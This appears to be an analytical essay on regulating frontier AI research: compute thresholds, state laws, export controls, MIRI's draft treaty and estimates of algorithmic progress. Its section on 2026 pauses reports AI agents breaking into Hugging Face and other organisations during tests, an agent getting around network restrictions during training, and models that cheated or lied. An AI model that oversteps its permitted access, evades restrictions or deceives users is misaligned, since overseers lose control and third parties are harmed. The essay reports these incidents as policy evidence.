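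Reasoning models show the weakness of a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If both figures are right, the presumption would apply to o1 but not to R1, which did about as well on some tests. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but this isn't automatic.

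In 2024, an early draft of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one above a compute threshold. Legislators removed that clause under political pressure, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller models outside its scope might be just as dangerous.

In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned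 the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois has also legislated on frontier developers.

Federal export rules control hardware, and since October 2022 they have required companies to get a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The main measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800.

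In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and did not cover architectures. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. American export law excludes most information that is public, as well as university research that the scientists intend to publish.

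| Rule | What triggers it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Selling a general-purpose model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP; certain banned practices | Training or releasing a model; using a model |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | Training or releasing a model |
| US chip export rules | A chip's performance and destination | Hardware |
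| US rule on model weights (rescinded) | Exporting unpublished weights of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Releasing a model |

None of the rules in the table forbids an AI architecture or stops a researcher from publishing one. An American secrecy order could cover an AI method, but only if someone tried to patent it. China comes closer to controlling algorithms directly. Since 2020, its companies have needed a licence to export certain technologies for recommending content to individual users, a category widely thought to include TikTok's algorithm. The rule still leaves Chinese companies free to research these technologies.

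### Pauses and restricted access in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Axios reported that OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

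Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, this pause covered the use of its most capable models with tools and all other training and testing of them with tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks in internal tests.

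These pauses applied to training, but they also restricted research, because a laboratory learns which methods work by training models. The pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will interrupt profitable work after a serious warning. But the companies chose the conditions and planned to resume once they had better safeguards. They can also withdraw promises to pause. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

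Restricting access is a milder step that controls the release and use of a model. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Restricting access also makes distillation harder, but OpenAI can still use the full model in its own research.

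In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to having evaluators, who would oversee training and release, without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Coordinating the pace could also limit research, but Anthropic did not commit to that step on its own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported.

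The White House refused to slow AI development. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord covers how companies supervise the training and release of their models. It is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

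## The proposed international ban on research into more capable AI

Current AI laws barely restrict research. The most detailed proposal to restrict it is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 and have since revised. Its fifteen articles would limit the size of training runs, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. The drafters know that no government is ready to sign it, but they wanted a text ready in case political leaders come to share their fears. MIRI's *Summary* suggests smaller steps in the meantime. The United States and China could first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then warn each other before large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

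### Limits on training

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a change. Other countries would join the agreement and might later join the Council. A Coalition Technical Body would inspect training runs, keep track of chips and propose new rules. The main limits are these:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
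| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, listed methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them extensively. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the best models of 2025 because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. They also expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap existing ships.

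Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. At half their top speed for 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A small group with that many undeclared chips could therefore pass the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned range, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP.

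For a training run between the two limits, the developer would submit the code and data in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. They could approve only methods on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body, and the draft defines "methods" to include architectures. If somebody invented a successor to the transformer, nobody could lawfully use it above 10²² FLOP until the Technical Body listed it. This is probably the most practical restriction on AI designs in the draft, because inspectors can enforce it by reading code at a known facility, without monitoring researchers' ideas.

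The Technical Body could also permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII restricts research itself and exists in two versions. The version in a preliminary draft by MIRI's team, which Yudkowsky and Soares put on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers far more than the current version in the MIRI report.

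| Kind of research | Restricted in the website's draft | Restricted in the MIRI report |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models | Methods that would bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs |
| Training spread over many computers | All such methods, and any method suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities or that people design to evade the limits |
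| AI other than machine learning | All of it | Work that materially advances towards superintelligence |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | Better designs and manufacturing |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Exempt unless the work advances general abilities |

The website's draft would restrict research on every alternative to machine learning, the approach in which a computer adjusts a program by running it on examples. These alternatives include older approaches, such as programs that follow rules written by hand, so a university group that wrote a rule-based program to plan bus routes would be doing restricted research. The MIRI report's proposal would not restrict that group's work. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the website's text a starting point, say that they are not policy experts and allow that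 it may contain foolish mistakes. Restricting even harmless alternatives to machine learning looks like one of those mistakes.

Both drafts divide restricted research into controlled research, which continues under monitoring, and prohibited research. Neither draft specifies which projects belong in which class. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify projects, answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundary of restricted research as the field changes. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change that boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

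Article VIII would bar member countries from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and from supplying tools or chips for it. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that nobody could escape the rule by dividing a project between countries, for example by having a company in one country hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Governments would presumably have to apply the same rules to their universities, so a lecturer might break the law just by teaching a prohibited method. The restrictions on training methods concern improvements, which suggests that lecturers could still teach the transformer.

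To enforce the ban, both the MIRI report and Article IX from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require each country to have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report a prohibited discovery they made by accident. The drafts leave the penalties to each country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests they could include prison. The MIRI report also suggests treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. It also includes an incentive modelled on a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

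Scher and colleagues give a precedent for almost every article. They cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for preventing a new technology. That protocol prohibits using and transferring the lasers, but they acknowledge that it does not prohibit testing them. They also write that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

### Why limits on chips would not be enough

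Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that if governments want to prevent superintelligence, limits on chips will fail unless research stops too. A reader can accept this argument and still doubt that preventing superintelligence justifies restricting research.

One reason for the proposed ban is that research keeps reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI ability. The MIRI report assumes a threefold reduction each year. To get the same protection, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large every year. After three years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to 16 ÷ 27, or about 0.6 of one chip. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and they think it would be wrong to try.

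Another reason to restrict research is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The proposal cites an estimate that a single design, the transformer, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Governments can prepare for a steady decline in the compute needed by lowering the limits on a schedule, but a jump may come with little warning.

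Finally, someone might develop a different approach to AI that works. The MIRI report asserts that such approaches would probably need far less compute than current methods, so chip limits would not stop them. This is the weakest of the three arguments. The report points out that people learn from much less data than current models do, so better methods probably exist, but that is little evidence of how soon anyone will find them. This argument would also justify restrictions on the widest range of research.

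### Is the danger too speculative?

In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, rejects the premise of such a ban. He writes that AI catastrophe is not a concrete danger in the way that nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids are. He finds it hard to believe that an AI could improve itself faster and faster, because the idea relies on strong assumptions about what intelligence is. He also suspects that some AI companies encourage fear of AI so that regulation will eliminate their competitors. That suspicion fits a licensing scheme better than the MIRI draft, which would stop even the leading companies from building better models.

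In reply, the MIRI report mostly cites expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent that year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25 percent. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10 percent is intolerable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

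The comparison with nuclear safety is weaker than it looks, because engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of real components, while the AI figures are personal judgments about something that has never happened. The survey also means that 62 percent of respondents put the chance below 10 percent. Still, a lack of data doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. Developers have failed to stop their models from cheating on tasks and lying to users, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These failures are direct evidence for the argument's claim that companies don't fully control their systems, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone.

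### What people would give up

The MIRI report admits that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. To limit these losses, the agreement would let people keep using existing models and would encourage specialised systems. A successor to the protein model AlphaFold would probably be legal, but a general system able to do all the work of a medical researcher would not, although many people expect the largest medical gains from such systems. The exemption would therefore protect a significant share of the benefits, but probably not those that matter to the people most optimistic about AI.

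Scher and colleagues argue that waiting until the danger is clearer, as some people would prefer, would make control harder. While companies have not yet trained a dangerous model, inspectors only need to monitor training. Once a model exists that is dangerous or can carry out AI research itself, inspectors must also monitor how everyone uses it. By then there would also be more chips to find, and some governments might have built secret data centres.

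Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until alignment researchers have succeeded for years and agree that their methods work on superintelligence, which could take decades. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but worry that it would not be enough. AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. The MIRI report calls this an irresponsible gamble, because systems strong enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous.

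A milder plan would slow development without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. People would lose fewer benefits than under a ban. But the plan assumes that a decade is long enough to learn how to control superintelligence, and MIRI does not think anyone can promise that.

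### Surveillance and freedom of research

Togelius argues that any effective rule would require policing personal computers. The mathematics of AI can run on any computer, and nobody knows which method will produce the next advance, so an agency would need broad authority to inspect whatever people do on their own devices. He thinks free speech includes a "freedom to compute", and he would regulate products according to their purpose, such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis, but not the underlying methods.

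Togelius and MIRI both think it would be wrong to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues propose the research ban partly to avoid ever having to. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from declaration, and very few individuals own more than that. But if the ban failed and methods kept improving, governments would have to choose between giving up and searching people's homes, as Togelius fears. His preferred rules on products would not help against a system that became dangerous in the laboratory before anyone sold it.

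The draft would still give governments considerable new powers. They could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside companies. Scher warns that officials could misuse such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes the least intrusive method and says many others would need great care. A government that already jails its critics could use a secret, changeable list of forbidden research as another pretext for doing so.

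In reply, the MIRI report argues that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply fits poorly with the rest of the report, which argues that nobody is on track to build a superintelligence that obeys anyone. It should appeal more to people who are optimistic about alignment, since they have more reason to worry about who would control a superintelligence. The report also proposes safeguards, including narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared between countries. Shared control would help against one government acting alone, but not if both leading governments wanted the same power over their own researchers.

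The ban also raises a moral disagreement that better safeguards would not settle. Many people value free inquiry for its own sake and would think it wrong to ban the teaching of a piece of mathematics, even if the ban did some good. Supporters of a ban can answer that freedom of research has never included a right to endanger others without their consent. Biologists accept limits on experiments that could start a pandemic, and most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have had no say in whether companies take the risk. This answer is persuasive for experiments that could themselves do harm, but less so for a paper that becomes dangerous only after someone else has spent a great deal of money and computing power on it.

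### Where is the line?

The MIRI report defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a proposed experiment against that definition. For large training runs, the draft avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Research has no comparable numerical limit, so someone must predict where an idea will lead. Scher admits that this is "inherently difficult", and his 2026 paper deliberately leaves open which research a ban should cover.

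Togelius adds that naming particular methods would be futile because researchers can usually get the same result in another way. Programs can plan by searching a tree of possible moves, solving a set of constraints or imitating evolution, and he says other networks can replace the transformer with comparable results. Article VIII partly addresses this problem because it defines restricted research by its likely effect. A method that sharply reduces the necessary compute would be restricted whatever its structure. Researchers would be less sure what is allowed under this definition, however.

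The narrower wording of the MIRI report creates a gap of its own. It restricts methods that would "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, yet steady progress can consist of many small improvements. If ten unrelated methods each save a tenth of the compute, together they reduce it to

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

of the original amount. That is nearly the whole threefold yearly gain that the report wants to prevent, and none of the ten methods is dramatic. The commentary on Article VIII points the other way, since it calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Under that reading, much ordinary computer engineering would need review. The drafters would have to choose between a rule that misses most of the progress and a rule that covers most of the field.

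The exemption for specific applications is also hard to apply. It might have covered the transformer, which began as a tool for translation. A regulator could instead ask whether a system also works well in other fields with few changes. That test would rule out an exemption for the transformer, but only after someone had tried it in another field, and by then anyone could have read the paper describing it. Requiring each project to name a single task would not help much either, because predicting the next word of a text sounds like a single task, and it led to chatbots.

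A definition is still possible. Legal systems work with vague terms such as "negligence", and the new American rules on dangerous biology also rely on judgments about likely effects. A board could start with the clearest cases, such as experiments meant to improve the training of general-purpose models, and accept that it will miss others. But the more experiments it misses, the less the ban will do to stop the progress cited to justify it.

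### Rivals who refuse

A ban in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to take part. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell to non-members. A country would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

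Countries that continued the banned work would face sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Article XII would authorise narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. The attackers would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the work stops. The MIRI Technical Governance Team compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack even without an agreement, and that agreed rules would make war less likely. That is possible, but a mistaken report about a secret data centre could also start a war that would not otherwise have happened. The risk is greatest if the suspected country has nuclear weapons, as do the two countries that would run the coalition.

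Most researchers in member countries would probably obey the ban. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The range seems reasonable for companies, which need investors and would have great difficulty raising billions of dollars for illegal research. It is much less certain for a government that secretly continues the research, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The MIRI report acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

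### Would the restrictions keep growing?

People who fear that regulation will outgrow its purpose often point to nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, kept adding safety requirements, and construction became slower and much more expensive. The Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia, which entered service in 2023, was the first in decades that an American company both started and finished. Critics say the rules prevented small risks from radiation while air pollution from coal power stations killed far more people.

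Regulation was only one reason the United States largely stopped building nuclear reactors. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, builders managed many projects badly, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned much of the public against reactors. Some people who want to halt AI find the case reassuring, because the country held back one promising technology without becoming a police state or giving up progress elsewhere. They have a point, but the case also shows that strict rules can hold back a whole industry for decades even when its product would have saved lives.

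The restrictions in the AI draft could easily grow in the same way. The Research Controls division could propose new categories, and according to the MIRI report, the ban might expand to other approaches to AI. The draft's definition of AI is already so broad that the drafters worry it could cover spellcheckers. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. A review conference every three years and each Council member's veto would restrain expansion. But the same veto would make the rules hard to loosen, because either the United States or China could keep a restriction in place after the evidence no longer supported it. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years because a single agency could act on reassuring results. The restrictions in an AI agreement would be less likely to grow if new ones on research expired unless both countries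 renewed them.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

Suppose that a ban reduces the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, it saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80 million

lives in expectation, which means on average over many cases with the same odds. If the reduction is a hundredth of that, the figure is 800,000. Both reductions sound small, yet the two results could lead to opposite decisions once the costs are included.

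The reduction itself depends on two things that people dispute. Let p be the probability of extinction without a ban, and w the share of that probability that a ban removes. Then

lives saved = 8 billion × p × w

If the banned research would have prevented 1 percent of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the ban would result in 600,000 additional deaths a year, or 12 million over twenty years.

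| Extinction risk without a ban (p) | Share of the risk removed (w) | Lives saved | Balance after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80 million | +68 million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 800,000 | −11.2 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 800,000 | −11.2 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | 8 million | −4 million |

With these numbers, a twenty-year ban is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. For somebody who puts the risk at 10 percent, the ban needs to remove only 1.5 percent of that risk. Even a ban that eliminated the risk would not be worthwhile to somebody who puts it at 0.1 percent. A five-year pause would result in 3 million deaths and be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.04 points, so the extra fifteen years need a separate justification.

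Other assumptions can change the result a lot. If AI would have prevented 10 percent of deaths instead of 1 percent, a twenty-year ban would lead to 120 million more deaths, and even a reduction of one percentage point would not offset them. If the ban stopped careful companies while a reckless one continued in secret, w could be negative, as Max More warned about relinquishment in general. The calculation treats all deaths alike, although extinction would kill children along with everyone else while new medicines would mostly help the old. It also leaves out war, repression and lost income.

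Counting people not yet born changes the estimate most. Extinction would then mean the loss of many times more than 8 billion lives, and a tiny reduction in its probability can outweigh almost any harm from a ban. Like Judge Warren's argument against *The Progressive*, this reasoning could justify almost any restriction. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive avoids that problem, and at a 10 percent risk the estimate can still favour a ban.

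Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. In the table, a 10 percent risk leads to both the best result and one of the two worst, depending on how much of the risk the ban removes. A high estimate of the danger justifies looking hard for something that works, but it doesn't show that a research ban would work.

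## Whether cheap computing would defeat a research ban

Powerful computers are sold openly and keep getting cheaper, and many people think this alone would defeat a ban on AI research. Some expect researchers to discover new methods on machines small enough to hide. Others expect methods to become so efficient that a small machine could train a dangerous model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that even if countries could verify a halt, better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. The paper nevertheless warns the United States and China against racing each other.

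A method found on a small machine may still need a large one to become dangerous, in which case limits on chips could contain it. Those limits would fail too if a small machine were also enough for the training.

### Discovering new methods on small machines

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing past discoveries had taken. He listed 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those from earlier versions of these models. All 36 concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he went back to the original paper, added up the operations needed to train every model in it, and noted how many operations per second the hardware could perform.

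The transformer was among the designs that needed the least computing. Vaswani and his colleagues trained all the models in their paper with about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Together, the chips had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. One H100 running at half speed could do the same arithmetic in less than a day.

Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. With no more than eight H100s each, they could still have developed about half. They could also have developed about half under a cap on total operations equal to the amount used to train GPT-2. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

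His list suggests that the figure of one half is too high for a small hidden group. Nine of the innovations took hardly any operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a whole model. But several of these nine are techniques for coordinating large numbers of chips, and testing them took the equivalent of up to 480 H100s. Only about a third of the 36 innovations clearly fit within both caps. The list also has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, including many of the largest experiments. One of these is DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. It took about 10²³ FLOP, or about ten months on eight H100s running at half speed.

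The estimates of computing needs are also too high in one respect, because researchers who had plenty of chips had no reason to economise. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. But published papers leave out most failed experiments, which makes the estimates too low. Barnett also had to leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, and he did not study the later stages of training that produce reasoning models.

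Discoveries are becoming more expensive. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap on compute would then stop much more research than it would have in the past, unless researchers are using so many chips only because they have them.

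These figures suggest that limits on training could not replace a research ban. Twenty-four of the 36 innovations took less than 10²² FLOP across all their experiments, the level at which the draft agreement's monitoring begins, and none took as much as 10²⁴, where its ban on training begins. Barnett works at MIRI, and his result supports MIRI's view that chip limits need to be combined with a research ban. But he published his estimate for each innovation, so others can check it.

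### Why small tests can mislead

Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much compute each innovation saves and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. They wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

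They began with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements made less than a twofold difference. Undoing all the changes together, including the transformer itself, made a 7.9-fold difference, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate effects. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

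The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language network before the transformer, in a range of sizes. A model's prediction error falls with training compute C roughly as

error = E + a ÷ Cᵇ

where E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b depend on the design. If b is larger, extra compute reduces the error faster. The transformers had a larger b than the LSTMs, so their advantage grew with scale. To get within 3.4 points of E, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To get within 2.5 points, it needed 29 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, even an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage.

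The other gain that depended on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. The Chinchilla study later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the test models. The correction took 10²³ FLOP to find, and by 2023 it was worth a gain of about 3.7-fold. A hidden group with a few chips could easily have made the same mistake and never discovered it.

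Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold improvement over eleven years. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. The total is uncertain because they trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond what they tested. The abstract of their 2026 conference version gives 6,930-fold, about twice as much. In both versions, nearly nine-tenths of the improvement comes from methods whose benefits grow with scale.

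A smaller study supports the same conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a language model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale. The paper also gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on models too small to run short of memory, and it seemed to offer little. It later became important for large models.

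Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, disagrees with this reasoning. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few experiments run at full scale. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is far more than most independent researchers can get, and more than the draft agreement would let anyone keep undeclared.

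The transformer is evidence for both sides. Its inventors needed very little compute, and its advantage over an LSTM is noticeable even in tiny models. But most of its value appeared only when companies trained it at a scale no small group could afford. A ban that tolerated small experiments would probably not have prevented its discovery, but limits on chips would have prevented most of its effects.

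The hidden clusters that worry MIRI are large enough to benefit from new algorithms, although another result from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that people with small computers gain little from them. With 10¹⁶ FLOP for training, all the algorithmic progress of the period may amount to just a 20-fold gain, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. But 16 H100s, the most that a group could keep undeclared under the draft, do 10¹⁶ FLOP in little more than a second at half speed. In less than three weeks, they could reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the transformer's advantage is in the hundreds.

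### Training a dangerous model on a small machine

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor r every year. The time until it has fallen by a factor F is

years = log F ÷ log r

The draft agreement monitors training from 10²² FLOP and bans it from 10²⁴. MIRI assumes that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years. If the factor were 6, the same fall would take about 2.6 years. Somebody could then avoid monitoring while training a model as good as those the agreement had banned.

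An undeclared cluster can also do more than 10²² FLOP if its owners are willing to break the rules. Sixteen H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. At half use they deliver

0.5 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

a year, or twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. If training one would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, as assumed in the last column of the table, efficiency would have to improve 4,000-fold before 16 H100s could do it in a year.

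| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to go from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time until 16 H100s can do today's 10²⁷ FLOP job in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 6.2 years | 11.2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 7.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

Falling chip prices matter less than better methods. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the capacity of 16 H100s will cost a tenth as much in nearly nine years. Many more groups could then afford to reach the limit, but cheaper chips would not increase what each group could do within it.

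DeepSeek-V3 is a common example of methods making up for a lack of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind Josephson's essay, compares its training with that of the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips and got a model that was no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is right, the training would have taken about twenty years on 16 of DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. The example shows that chip controls do not stop a well-equipped company, but it is weak evidence about what a group with 16 chips could do.

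### Why estimates of progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ largely because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues used results from hundreds of language models between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, which people usually round to 3. Gundlach and colleagues get about 2.1-fold for the same years by adding up the innovations they could account for. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions two other figures near 3: Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold, and an estimate of about 3-fold that another study by Gundlach and colleagues made from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. These two figures support the estimate by Ho and colleagues less than their closeness suggests, because one is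 a guess and the other comes from prices.

The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). "Catch-up" progress is the speed at which developers reproduce an existing ability with less compute. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and fits a line through those that reached a given ability with the least compute. It includes gains from post-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

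This estimate could be too high for three reasons. Developers can train a small model on a larger model's outputs, and the small model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger one. Developers may also tune later models to the tests that researchers use for comparison. Finally, reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which is not counted in training compute.

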